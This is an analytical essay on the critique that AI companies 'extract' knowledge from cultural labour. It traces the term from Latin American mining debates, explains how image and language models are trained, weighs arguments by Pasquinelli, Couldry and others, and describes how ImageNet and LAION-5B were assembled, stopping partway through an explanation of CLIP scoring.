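# Knowledge extractivism in AI: how training datasets are built from cultural labour, and the critiques of it

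## Where the idea of extractivism comes from, and how AI models are trained

Knowledge extractivism is a term critics use for the way companies build artificial intelligence out of other people's work. Generative models, which produce pictures, text or music on request, depend on huge collections of existing pictures, writing and recordings, much of which people put online for other reasons. Critics argue that companies treat these works as free raw material, taking them in bulk, turning them into models the companies own, and giving little back. Defenders answer that training draws general patterns from works without taking the works away, much as artists have always learned from one another.

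Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler brought the phrase "knowledge extractivism" into the debate on AI with an essay in 2020. The word "extractivism" is older and comes from Latin American disputes over mines, oil wells and soybean fields, where it had a fairly exact meaning.

### Mines, wells and soy fields

Economists were writing about "extractive industries" by the 1950s, and the World Bank later made the label popular. In Brazil, *extractivismo* also refers to something close to the opposite of plunder. An "extractive reserve" there is a forest where people may gather only what can grow back, an arrangement that owes much to the demands of Amazonian rubber tappers. The Uruguayan ecologist Eduardo Gudynas gave the term a precise definition. Domínguez Martín (2021), in *El extractivismo y sus despliegues conceptuales*, credits him with coining it in 2009, but Gudynas himself says it was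 already in use.

In *Extractivismos*, Gudynas (2015) sets three conditions for extractivism, and an activity must meet all of them. People must extract a natural resource in large volume or at high intensity, the resource must undergo little or no processing before it leaves, and at least half of it must be exported. A gravel quarry may wreck a hillside, but it is not extractivism because builders use the gravel domestically. Organic food grown for export usually doesn't qualify because the volume is too small. Soy monoculture qualifies, and so does small-scale gold panning in the Amazon. Each miner moves little earth, but the mercury does intense damage, the combined quantity is large, and most of the gold leaves the country.

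Volume includes all the material miners move, even what they discard. Gudynas estimates that producing a tonne of Bolivian silver means removing about 7,500 tonnes of material, so the 5,900 tonnes the country recorded as output between 2006 and 2011 required removing more than 44 million tonnes of rock and soil. The export condition has a political purpose, because when demand, prices and investment come from abroad, a village has much less power over the mine next to it, and often the national government does too.

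The Ecuadorian economist Alberto Acosta used nearly the same definition but began with the history. In passages quoted in Grosfoguel's *Del «extractivismo económico» al «extractivismo epistémico» y al «extractivismo ontológico»* (2016), he writes that extractivism began to take shape some 500 years ago with the conquest of the Americas, Africa and Asia, when some regions came to specialise in raw materials and others in manufactures. Acosta calls it a mechanism of colonial and neocolonial plunder. *Extractivism and Extractivismo* (Riofrancos, 2020) traces this line of thought to dependency theory, a Latin American school which held that countries exporting raw materials remain subordinate to the countries that buy them. Riofrancos also notes that dependency theorists wanted their countries to develop by a better route, whereas the critics of extractivism came to reject development itself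 as the goal and gave the leading political role to communities living beside mines and wells.

### From ore to knowledge

In February 2013, during the Idle No More protests over Indigenous rights in Canada, the journalist Naomi Klein interviewed Leanne Betasamosake Simpson, a Mississauga Nishnaabeg writer, in *Dancing the World into Being*. Klein suggested that extraction was a mindset as well as an industry. Simpson agreed, and said there is "a cognitive extraction" alongside the physical kind. Her main example dates from the late 1980s, when a United Nations report, *Our Common Future*, prompted environmentalists to look for traditional knowledge. As she describes it, they separated useful teachings from the people who held them and the languages they were taught in, then fitted them into their own way of thinking. She said settlers had done the same with the canoe and the kayak.

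Simpson describes extraction as taking without consent, and says it "removes all of the relationships that give whatever is being extracted meaning". Her alternative is "deep reciprocity", in which whoever takes something stays, lives with the consequences and gives something back. Campaigners for Indigenous data governance now ask much the same of people who build datasets.

Gudynas's three conditions don't include consent. A mine that every neighbour had approved would still count as extractivist if it shipped enough raw copper abroad. He uses a separate word, *extrahección*, for projects that violate people's rights, especially by force. It comes from a Latin verb that he glosses as tearing out with violence. When Simpson applied the economic term to a new material, she therefore also shifted its focus from the flow of goods to the relationship between taker and source.

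Grosfoguel, a sociologist at Berkeley, built on the interview three years later and named the pattern "epistemic extractivism", or the extraction of knowledge. In his account, the taker strips ideas of their context and politics and converts them into money, as when a corporation patents traditional knowledge, or academic prestige, as when a professor presents borrowed ideas as original. He draws on the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui, who said that in the world's system of knowledge "we" produce the raw material and get a finished product back. She included well-known scholars of decolonisation in her complaint, and accused one of them, Walter Mignolo, of recycling her work on internal colonialism. *Resisting scientific extractivism* makes a related charge about research with marginalised groups, that academics reduce people's experience to raw data and keep most of the benefit.

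The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff gives the most compact definition. Her *Extractivist epistemologies* (2022) argues that extractive projects give rise to their own ideas about what knowledge is. Her central point, quoted in Concept Cartography's entry on *epistemic extractivism*, is that this way of thinking treats knowledge as "separable from its origin, without subsequent loss", and so turns it into a commodity to which someone can hold exclusive rights by contract. The same entry gives patents on plant material as an example. A company may isolate a compound from a plant that healers have used for generations, then patent it. In the extractivist view, the compound is all there is to the knowledge, and the healers are only its source.

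### The objection that the word now covers too much

Gudynas had already rejected this kind of extension. In 2015 he cited "extractivisms" of the mind or the emotions as examples of the loose usage that made a strict definition necessary, and he thought it an exaggeration to treat the word as a synonym for capitalism. Gudynas also edited the journal issue in which Grosfoguel's article appeared, and Grosfoguel thanks him for publishing it even though Gudynas did not share many of its premises.

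His reason was practical. Some people in the Latin American debate maintained that any use of nature is extractivism. Gudynas (2018), in an article also called *Extractivismos*, points out that this puts a peasant's plot and a vast soy plantation in the same category. Defenders of mining can then say that their critics would forbid farming. Without a precise definition, nobody can say which activities should stop and which may continue, or think clearly about alternatives. More recently, Science for the People's *Extractivism in the Anthropocene* objects to academics who apply the concept to the whole range of modern economic, political and cultural problems, and Forero (2023), in *Extractivismo*, finds that most of the few conceptual studies of the subject lack a clear definition.

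*A Critique of the Extractive Operations of Capital* (Gago and Mezzadra, 2017) gives the fullest reply. It argues that the narrow definition misses how extraction now works even in mining, where financial markets help set prices and digital systems organise transport. It also identifies a mechanism of extraction that does not depend on ore, in which businesses draw value from cooperation they did not organise. A factory owner, by contrast, hires workers under contract and organises what they do. For example, a lender profits from the informal work by which poor households repay their debts, and Facebook profits from its users' conversations. Gago and Mezzadra call this relation extractive because the company stands partly outside the activity it profits from, though they add that Facebook's algorithms also shape what its users do.

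In *Extractive Orientations*, Bridge (2023) includes AI among the subjects now described as extraction and accepts points from both sides. He writes that the word stops distinguishing one thing from another if it is applied to everything. But he also finds that using it widely helps people see similarities between cases they would otherwise study separately, and that much of its force comes from the "ex", the moral claim that somebody removed something from where it belonged. Even Grosfoguel kept the phrase in quotation marks and warned that economic and epistemic extractivism are not equivalent.

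For AI the objection has a definite result. Training on pictures and text is not extractivism in Gudynas's sense, if only because a drawing is not a natural resource. It is also a finished work, while copper ore is the start of one, and copying it leaves no hole in the ground. Anyone who makes the charge is relying on the wider sense and has to show which of its features are present. That leaves the wrong itself, if there is one, still to establish: an illustrator whose work a company took unfairly is no better off because the word was coined for mines. The features to look for are these:

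- The taking happens on a very large scale, or does serious damage where it happens.
- The material counts as raw at the point of taking, and most of the gain arises elsewhere, where the people it came from have little say.
- Nobody obtained those people's consent.
- The taker cuts the material off from its makers and its setting, and assumes that nothing is lost by doing so.
- Somebody ends up with exclusive rights over the result.
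- Little returns to the source, whether as money, credit or care.

### How a picture becomes part of a model

Suppose an illustrator paints a grey heron in watercolour, scans the painting and posts it on her website with the caption "Grey heron in a flooded field". She hopes an art director will see it.

A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, visits the page. It may belong to an AI company or to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Someone building a dataset then searches the copied pages for images with text attached, and saves the web address of the heron picture with its caption. LAION-5B, an open dataset released in 2022, is a list of about 5.86 billion such pairs. To train a model on such a list, developers download the pictures and shrink or crop each to a standard size. At 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel,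 the heron picture becomes 786,432 numbers.

The model is also made of numbers. Its weights, hundreds of millions or many billions of them, determine how it turns an input into an output, and before training they are random. Training consists of setting the model a task, measuring its error and nudging every weight so that the error shrinks. Stable Diffusion and its relatives use the task of removing noise. The training program mixes the picture *x* with random speckle *ε*:

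*noisy picture* = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

When *a* is close to 1 the heron is almost intact, and when it is close to 0 almost nothing remains but speckle. The model receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and has to estimate *ε*. Its error *L* is the squared difference between the estimate and the speckle that the program really added. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, to save computing.) The program then works out, for every weight *w*, how *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and moves the weight a small distance the other way:

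*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step uses the heron picture together with a batch of others, often a thousand or more, so the heron changes any one weight very little. The same picture may be used again several times. After hundreds of thousands of steps, the weights contain patterns that helped to reduce the error across the whole collection, such as how watercolour bleeds at an edge and which shapes tend to accompany the word "heron".

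A language model goes through the same loop, but its task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. If the illustrator's blog has the sentence "the heron stood in the flooded field", the model receives everything up to and including "flooded" and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "field". If that probability rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the error falls from 1.61 to 1.39.

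After training, the company can delete its copy of the heron picture and the model will work as before. When a customer types "watercolour of a heron at dawn", the program runs the noise task in reverse. It starts with pure speckle and repeatedly uses the model to predict what to remove, usually over some tens of steps, until there is a picture. It does not search through stored pictures. Experiments can test whether the weights nevertheless retain some works closely enough to reproduce them.

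The company owns the resulting weights. It can keep them secret and charge for each generated picture, or publish them. The illustrator still has her painting and website, but no share in the weights.

### Makers and labellers

More than one kind of human work goes into an AI model, and writing on AI often conflates them. One kind is labelling work, for which companies hire people, often through contractors in poorer countries, to label images, flag violent or sexual material, write sample answers and rank a model's outputs so that further training can favour the better ones. The pay may be low and the material distressing, but the workers have an employer, a task and a wage, and the usual questions about working conditions apply.

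The illustrator, by contrast, made her picture for her own purposes before the AI company had any dealings with it, and she has no contract with the company. Cultural labour in this sense includes not only painting and writing but also a volunteer's corrections to a Wikipedia article, an archivist's dating of an old photograph, and the illustrator's six-word caption, without which her picture of the heron would have been far less useful for training. A caption does the same job in a dataset as a paid label, but its writer has a different relation to the company. Gago and Mezzadra draw this distinction between the factory and Facebook. The illustrator is even further removed from the AI company than a Facebook user is from Facebook, because the AI company neither hosted her picture nor had any part in getting her to make it.

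Some cases are harder to classify. A person who clicks on every square with a traffic light to pass a website's security check is labelling images without pay, and an artist whom a company commissions to draw training examples is doing cultural labour under contract. But the charge of knowledge extractivism mainly concerns people like the illustrator, who may never find out that her heron was in the dataset, whereas a labeller with a grievance can at least name the employer and point to the terms of the job.

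## The argument that AI extracts knowledge from collective labour

In a 2020 essay, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli and the artist Vladan Joler explain one of Joler's large maps of technical systems. In the revised text, *The Nooscope Manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2021), they treat a machine-learning model as an optical instrument, something like a microscope for looking into the mass of what people have written, pictured and done. The name "Nooscope" combines the Greek words for "knowledge" and "look". The comparison comes from Leibniz, who wrote in 1677 that a numerical language for concepts would strengthen the mind far more than lenses strengthen the eye.

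They chose the optical metaphor partly to demystify AI, since people don't think of telescopes as intelligent and know that lenses distort. In their diagram, the training dataset is the object under observation, the learning algorithm is the instrument, and the statistical model is the resulting picture. Light travels from the data through the algorithm, which compresses it, and the model then bends it outwards onto the world. The metaphor is loose, because the model is both the picture and a lens. Distortion enters at three points: society is unequal before anyone records it, the people who assemble a dataset select and label data by their own categories, and the algorithm amplifies both.

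### From the dataset to the division of labour

Pasquinelli and Joler divide the making of a dataset into four stages: production, capture, formatting and labelling. The illustrator produces her heron by painting it, and her scanner captures it as a file. In formatting, somebody arranges the file with millions of others in a dataset. Labelling attaches a category or description to each item, which the illustrator had already done by writing a caption. Pasquinelli and Joler's own example is a museum archive, which lists each artwork by author, year and medium.

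The essay denies that raw data exist, because people make choices at every stage. This seems to conflict with the charge of extractivism, which normally concerns raw material. The two claims are compatible only if "raw" describes how a company treats the material. The heron painting is already finished and captioned when the company collects it, and the company pays for neither the painting nor the caption. The photographs in ImageNet, the dataset behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, were treated in the same way. Its creator, Fei-Fei Li, downloaded free pictures from services such as Flickr and hired online workers to sort them for a few cents per task. The people who had taken the photographs were not part of the transaction.

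In this account, learning is compression. Pasquinelli and Joler put ImageNet at about 150 gigabytes and Inception v3, a Google network trained on it to name what is in a picture, at 92 megabytes, a ratio of roughly 1,600 to 1. They give ImageNet's size as 14 million pictures, but Google trained Inception v3 on a subset of about 1.3 million, and the 150 gigabytes fit the subset. The network has around 70 bytes for each picture in that subset, about the size of a short sentence. It keeps information that helps distinguish one kind of thing from another, such as a heron from a stork, and loses most of the rest.

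They think that companies profit from this compression while society loses cultural diversity. They also point out that compression can introduce errors. When Google engineers ran an ImageNet network in reverse to generate pictures, its dumbbells came with a human arm attached, presumably because the photographs usually showed someone lifting one. They call AI "a map of the territory without community access and community consent", and claim that models can only improvise within the styles of their training data. Later models have produced results that nobody had written down before, so that last claim now looks wrong, but the economic argument does not depend on it.

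The economic argument rests on the idea that every training dataset is implicitly "a diagram of the division of human labour", which AI analyses to automate that labour. Street photographs with the pedestrians outlined record the visual work drivers do to spot people. In a captioned painting of a heron, the caption resembles the brief an art director sends, and the painting is what the illustrator delivers. Billions of such pairs record the job of turning briefs into pictures, which an image generator then does.

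Other datasets fit the thesis less well. A table of temperatures, for example, records the weather rather than anyone's labour. Pasquinelli and Joler answer that scientific data also depend on labour, because somebody has to plan and take the measurements. But a dataset that people worked to make isn't necessarily a record of their work, and if any human effort behind the data is enough to support the thesis, no dataset could count against it. Pasquinelli and Joler also infer that a 1% error rate in image recognition would make roughly 99% of routine visual work replaceable. This doesn't follow, because a security guard whose camera recognises nearly everything may still have to decide how to respond.

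### The general intellect

The essay draws on an old theory about where machines come from. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that people mostly invent machines by imitating the way work is already divided. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, developed this idea into a system in 1832. In his account, a manager splits a job into simple operations, each with its own tool, and joining those tools to one source of power makes a machine. Babbage's Difference Engine applied the same idea to arithmetic. He designed it to mechanise the division of labour that the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had used to calculate logarithm tables. Babbage also saw that dividing the work saves wages, because an employer no longer has to pay a highly skilled worker for the easy parts.

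Marx took over this theory and added a question about knowledge. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (Pasquinelli, 2019) traces the phrase "general intellect" to the socialist William Thompson, who warned in 1824 that knowledge could become an instrument "capable of being detached from labour and opposed to it". For Marx, the general intellect is the knowledge and skill that a whole society has built up, considered as a productive force. He used the expression once, in English, in notebooks of 1857–58 now called the *Grundrisse*. There he suggested that machines might absorb so much social knowledge that hours of labour would cease to be the source of wealth, and capitalism would lose its foundation. In *Capital* he dropped this prediction and wrote instead of the "collective worker", meaning everyone who cooperates in production. Pasquinelli thinks Marx wanted to avoid setting skilled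 artisans apart from the rest of the working class.

The phrase "general intellect" is far more prominent in the work of Marx's readers than in Marx's own writing. The *Grundrisse* wasn't published until 1939, and Italian Marxists made the pages where it appears famous only after that. In *Marx against Marx*, Spence (2019) argues that the general intellect isn't the main theme of those pages.

Pasquinelli applied the idea to present-day AI in his book *The Eye of the Master*. *The Automation of General Intelligence* (Pasquinelli, 2023), which comes from the book, presents his main argument. A loom copies one fixed arrangement of tasks, while a foundation model, which a company trains once on a vast dataset and then adapts to many uses, can copy many. The same kind of training works on a driver's movements and on a translator's sentences, so engineers no longer have to study each trade and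 design a machine for it. Pasquinelli calls this "the automation of automation". Because developers build these models from cultural heritage and shared knowledge, he considers them the closest thing yet to a mechanised general intellect.

The book also traces AI to psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental ability. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built an early neural network called the perceptron in the 1950s, drew on psychometric methods. In Pasquinelli's view, AI still serves the old purpose of ranking people, because whatever a machine can do comes to count as a lower kind of skill.

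Reviewers disagreed about how much the history explains. New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines* called the book probably the most sophisticated critical theory of AI so far, but found the link between the perceptron and the division of labour less well developed. Hall, in *30-Second Book Review No.3*, wrote his verdict as a mock chatbot prompt and complained that the book uses a nineteenth-century theory of labour to settle the politics of AI in advance.

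Generative models complicate the old principle, restated by Pasquinelli, that work has to become mechanical before a machine can replace it. Weaving and arithmetic had gone through that process. Watercolour illustration mostly had not been divided into separate operations, but models learned to produce it from finished pictures. The idea of the general intellect therefore explains the automation of cultural labour better than the factory division of labour does. The New Left Review piece makes a similar point when it notes that earlier machines took over the thought in manual work, while current models are made from human discourse itself.

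### Life, humanness and the commons

Other critics agree that AI companies take something from people at large but disagree about what. Couldry and Mejias (2019) say in *Making data colonialism liveable* that it is human life. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) is about minerals and energy as much as data. Morreale and colleagues, who write about the "unwitting labourer", say that companies extract "humanness". An article on large language models in the online magazine Bot Populi describes the enclosure of a knowledge commons.

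| Account | What companies take | From whom | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquinelli and Joler | Knowledge and skill recorded in data | Workers, including everyone who makes culture | Companies turn common knowledge into machines that they control and use to replace labour |
| Couldry and Mejias | Human life in the form of data | Anyone whose daily life passes through digital systems | It dispossesses people and subjects them to whoever collects the data |
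| Crawford | Minerals, energy, labour and data | Mining regions, low-paid workers, people recorded in datasets | The costs fall on people with little power, and material from public life becomes a private asset |
| Morreale and colleagues | The ways people perceive, judge and choose | Users who don't know they are training AI | They work unpaid, without consent, for a purpose they did not choose |
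| Bot Populi | Shared knowledge and culture | The communities that create and maintain it | Firms control the result, and the communities get neither a say nor a return |

*The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2022) credits the term "data colonialism" to Thatcher and colleagues, who proposed it in 2016 as a metaphor inspired by the geographer David Harvey's idea that capitalism expands by dispossessing people. Couldry and Mejias insist that they mean it literally. They reject the slogan that data is the new oil, because oil existed before anyone drilled for it, whereas data about people's lives exist because companies arranged those lives to leave records. This argument describes a social network well but the heron painting badly, because the illustrator would have painted it even if no AI company had ever existed.

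Couldry and Mejias applied the theory to generative AI in a Truthout article, *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data*. Britain treated Australia as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, although people had lived there for millennia. Couldry and Mejias argue that AI companies now treat emails, photographs and posts in the same way. They consider copyright too narrow a remedy because the high-profile lawsuits they discuss concern novelists, artists and newspapers, not everyone else's emails and uploads. By October 2025, Couldry had extended the argument to the use of AI. According to Bruns (2025), in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism of Artificial Intelligence*, he told a conference that people who use AI also supply their questions, ideas and changes of plan as new training material.

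Crawford, who had earlier worked with Joler to map how an Amazon smart speaker is made, treats AI as an extractive industry both literally and figuratively. The first chapter of her book describes a lithium mine in Nevada. The chapter on data opens with police photographs of people who had no chance to refuse, which a US government agency used to test face recognition.

Morreale and colleagues base their theory on four cases:

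- **reCAPTCHA.** The test that asks website visitors to prove they are human used to show two distorted words. The system already knew one of them. The other came from a scanned page that software couldn't read, and visitors couldn't tell which was which, so they had to transcribe both. By 2011 their answers had helped to digitise the Google Books archive and 13 million *New York Times* articles.
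- **Spotify.** The company learns which songs belong together from billions of playlists. Software from The Echo Nest, which it bought in 2014, reads blogs and reviews to find out that listeners call an artist "jangle pop".
- **Generators.** Programmers put code on GitHub to store it, share it or impress employers, and the company's Copilot tool learned from it to write code. Asked to complete an "about me" page, an early version kept producing links to the profiles of one real engineer, David Celis. The case also covers image and music generators.
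- **Spam filters.** When somebody marks an email as spam, the filter gets another labelled example.

A person is an unwitting labourer if they don't know they are helping to train an AI system, haven't consented to it, receive no wage, and were acting for another reason. The spam filter is the weakest example, because people who mark spam want less of it, which the training gives them. Copilot is the strongest, because it was trained on programmers' code and can do some of their work.

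In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google* (2016), the plaintiffs argued that Google had made them work without pay through reCAPTCHA. The court accepted that Google profited but saw no loss to users, because no reasonable consumer would expect payment for typing a word. Morreale and colleagues argue that this reasoning is circular, since the lack of payment is why people don't expect it.

Enclosure originally meant the fencing of common fields in England, which turned land that villagers had shared into private property. A Bot Populi article applies the term to language models and lists five harms: companies appropriate works without consent, strip them of context, sell a product that competes with the people who made them, concentrate the profit, and make expression more uniform. Companies then protect their datasets and methods as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check or build on them. The article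 also describes a dilemma for speakers of languages that datasets neglect. If companies leave their language out, the models work badly for them, but if companies scrape it, the speakers are included and still have no say. The article calls this "extractive inclusion".

### The shared argument

Taken together, these critics are making an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Generative models owe much of what they can do to material that a very large number of people made.
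2. Companies used this material without asking most of those people.
3. Companies turn it into models that they own and control.
4. The companies keep most of the gain, while some of the people who made the material end up worse off.
5. It is wrong to use what people have made in this way, without consent and with little return, to build private property.
6. So it is wrong to build models as companies now do.

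Models almost certainly depend on other people's work. According to the Truthout article, OpenAI told legislators that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. It is harder to say how much of the models' value comes from that material. Pasquinelli and Joler rank data as the first source of value and algorithms as the second, but much of the web existed for years before anyone could build a good chatbot from it. Doing so also required new methods and a great deal of computing, and there is no obvious rule for dividing the credit. Recent models also learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, though developers usually start this training with a model that has already learned from human writing.

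In *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025), a lecture that extends his book, Pasquinelli argues that AI will always depend on collective labour because models deteriorate when trained on text generated by other models, a problem known as model collapse. He also said that language models were already struggling because of it. They have kept improving since, so model collapse is at most a danger that developers have to manage.

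Most of the people whose work is in the datasets were never asked, but some had given permission in advance. A photographer who chooses a Creative Commons licence allows strangers to copy the picture under stated conditions, and open-source programmers do the same with code. Pasquinelli and Joler call the use of such photographs in face recognition a backlash that the licences' inventor, Lawrence Lessig, could not have predicted. Even where people gave permission, it is debatable whether it covers a use that nobody had thought of.

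Defenders of training say that publishing a work invites people to read it and learn from it. The illustrator put her heron online so that strangers would look at it, and if a student can study it without asking, they argue, a company can too. Morreale and colleagues would answer that she wanted an art director to see it, and that the company used her decision to publish for another purpose. That difference in purpose is not enough to make the use wrong, because critics, parodists and historians also use works in ways their makers never intended, and culture would suffer if they needed permission.

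Search engines are a better comparison because they also copy web pages in bulk for profit. Most site owners accepted this because the engines sent them visitors. Pasquinelli considers even Google's original ranking method an early form of knowledge extractivism, because it used links that other people had made. Anyone who thinks search was a fair exchange has to accept that what people get in return matters, rather than the copying itself. Image generators ordinarily don't send visitors to the websites of the illustrators whose work they were trained on.

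The claim that companies end up owning the result is true of models they keep secret, but less true of models whose weights anyone can download, such as early versions of Stable Diffusion. Bot Populi itself recommends openly developed models and names BLOOM, a multilingual language model from an international research project. Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, but "enclosure" doesn't describe publishing its weights. An illustrator may be just as angry about an open model, but her complaint is then about consent or competition.

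Users of these models clearly benefit from them. IT for Change's *Governing AI for the Cultural Commons*, a report critical of the industry, lists easier entry into the arts and the preservation of heritage among the benefits, and according to Bruns's notes, Couldry accepts that language models are useful in some contexts. Critics reply that people benefit only as customers, on terms the company sets. Pasquinelli says workers now have to buy access to AI to do their jobs, and so pay for the automation of part of their own work. This fairly describes a translator whose clients expect the speed and low prices of machine translation, but not someone who gets free help with a letter to a landlord. Benefits to users weaken the claim that society gets little back, but they go to whoever uses the model, regardless of how much that person contributed, and they don't address the question of consent.

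### What is lost when the original stays

The words "extraction", "dispossession" and "enclosure" seem wrong if copying takes nothing away. When a company copies the illustrator's heron, the illustrator still has it. Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Ore and pasture are rival, so villagers who lost their common could no longer graze their sheep there, whereas Wikipedia remains free to read however many companies train on it. Thompson had noticed this about knowledge by 1824, when he wrote, "The more it is diffused, the more it multiplies itself," in the same book from which Pasquinelli traces the general intellect.

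Critics have three replies. One is that the company takes exclusive control of something new, the model, which it could not have built without the common stock of knowledge. But this shows only that the people who contributed to that stock have no share in the model, not that they have lost the knowledge. Failing to share a gain can be unfair, even very unfair, but it is different from taking something away.

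The second reply is that commissions are scarce. A client who needs a picture of a heron for a book cover will pay for only one. If the client generates it with AI, the illustrator keeps her old painting but loses the new commission. Bot Populi reports that some concept artists in games and film say this has happened to them. The illustrator could lose the same job to a model trained only on licensed pictures, so the copying as such doesn't cause the loss. But if the model was trained on her pictures without payment, her own work helped to make the tool that replaced her.

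The third reply is that a commons such as Wikipedia needs upkeep. People have to keep writing and correcting it, and they may stop if readers get the same facts from a chatbot and no longer visit. The knowledge would still be non-rival, but maintaining it takes attention and effort, which are rival. The comparison with enclosure would then be much closer, because something people shared would decay. This prediction can be tested by counting visits, edits and answers.

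Because knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not prevent another's, training is not theft in the way that carrying off a painting is. Non-rivalry does not answer the complaints about lost income, neglected commons and unshared gains, and the first two depend on evidence that a theory of extraction cannot supply.

### Exploitation, rent and conquest

Several of these critics call the wrong exploitation, a term they take from Marx. In his theory, a worker sells her capacity to work for a certain time. If she produces the value of her wage in five hours of an eight-hour day, the employer keeps what she produces in the other three, and that surplus is the source of profit. The illustrator's case doesn't fit this theory, because she never worked for the company and her picture already existed. Marx remarked in *Capital* that science generally costs the capitalist nothing,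 but he didn't conclude that capitalists exploit the scientists whose work they use.

Morreale and colleagues widen the concept. They follow feminists who argued that unpaid housework sustains the economy, and conclude that surplus value can come from people outside any wage relation. That may be right about reCAPTCHA, where the company designs the task and makes people do it before they can enter a site. It is harder to accept for a painting that the company neither requested nor influenced. Another drawback of the wider definition is that asking the illustrator first would not put things right, because Morreale and colleagues hold that exploitation can occur even where people have consented.

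Pasquinelli's lecture points to a better fit by describing the income of AI companies as monopoly rent, which is what an owner can charge for access to something that others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. A landowner may collect rent on a spring without having made the water or employed anyone to carry it. Similarly, a company could charge for access to a model full of collective knowledge without having exploited the illustrator in Marx's sense. The word "monopoly" is the weak part of this description, because where several companies sell similar models and others give theirs away, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them, and much of the rent goes to users. Pasquinelli calls the position of these firms volatile, and how much rent they collect is an empirical question.

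A more basic objection to the comparison with colonialism is that it leaves out the killing. Colonial powers conquered, enslaved and massacred people, and AI companies do not do this to the illustrators whose work they download. Couldry and Mejias answer that they are comparing the long-run economic role of colonialism, which seized resources, made the seizure seem normal, and so fuelled capitalism's growth. In the University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us*, the journalist Karen Hao, who compares AI companies to empires, concedes that they lack the "overt violence" of the old empires but says they seize resources as those did, including the work of artists and writers. In his 2025 lecture, Couldry used the term "symbolic violence" for companies forcing AI into everyday software and communication.

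Calling an unwanted button in a word processor "violence" doesn't help the case. Mejias and Couldry's four-stage scheme for colonialism, which Lawfare summarises as exploration, exploitation, expansion and extermination, doesn't help either, because the last stage has no obvious counterpart in the making of a dataset. *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* objects that the theory treats colonialism as a fixed essence and neglects its material history, and argues that China in particular calls for a different account.

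A narrower comparison with *terra nullius* still holds. Colonial lawyers declared land unowned because its inhabitants did not hold it in a form European law recognised, and a company that treats everything reachable on the web as free to take reasons similarly. The comparison is closest when the material comes from people a colonial state dispossessed, as when a company scrapes recordings of elders speaking a language that government schools had punished their children for using.

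## How image datasets are assembled

Fei-Fei Li's team built ImageNet by taking nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and looking for hundreds of photographs of each. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. The team typed each noun into several image search engines, in several languages, and downloaded the results, only about one in ten of which matched the noun. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then sorted them. A worker saw a term such as "Burmese cat", its definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed one. A photograph was added to ImageNet once enough workers had chosen it. The full collection has 14 million pictures under 21,841 headings, and according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, about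 49,000 workers in 167 countries did the labelling.

The word list included 2,832 headings for kinds of people. Yang, Li and their colleagues judged 1,593 of them unsafe because they were insults or could offend when applied to the wrong person. About 600,000 photographs were filed under the unsafe headings, which the artwork ImageNet Roulette made notorious in 2019.

### Captions in place of labellers

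Checking by hand limits how large a dataset can get. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, work out that one person looking at each picture in LAION-5B for a second, in an ordinary working week, would need 781 years. LAION, a German nonprofit that the schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021, had nobody check them. It relied on text that people had already attached to their pictures, and on software that scores how well text and picture match. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, set out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

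1. Go through the web pages in Common Crawl and pull out every image tag that has alternative text.
2. Run a language detector on the text and sort it into English, another language or undetected.
3. Download the picture from its address.
4. Discard the pair if the text has fewer than 5 characters or the picture file is smaller than 5 kilobytes. Discard malicious, oversized and redundant pictures too.
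5. Score the match between picture and text with CLIP, a model from OpenAI. Discard English pairs that score below 0.28 and all others below 0.26.
6. Save the picture's address, the text, the score and a few other details, but not the picture.

Alternative text is a description of an image in a web page's code. Screen readers speak it aloud for blind visitors, and search engines use it to index the image, but most people never see it. The illustrator's heron would therefore pass step 1 only if she had typed "Grey heron in a flooded field" into the alternative text box; a caption with the same words under the painting would not count.

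About 300 small rented computers downloaded the images. Each processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links take four to six months, which fits the dates LAION gives, September 2021 to January 2022. Step 5 removed around 90% of the pairs. Of the 5.85 billion that remained, 2.32 billion had English text, 2.26 billion had text in another language, and 1.27 billion had text whose language the detector couldn't identify, often a product or place name. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that the remaining pairs include 700 million duplicate images.

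ImageNet paid its labellers, while LAION-5B had no labellers. The open-source developers who wrote the software were unpaid, and volunteers lent their own computers. Schuhmann and colleagues also state that nobody notified the people whose pictures and words went into the dataset.

### The CLIP score

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, 512 of them in the version LAION used, which one can think of as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. OpenAI trained the networks on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, adjusting them so that a picture's arrow points closer to the arrow of its own caption than to those of other captions. Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows, *u* and *v*, point the same way:

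similarity = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*₅₁₂*v*₅₁₂) / (|*u*| · |*v*|)

Here |*u*| is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1.

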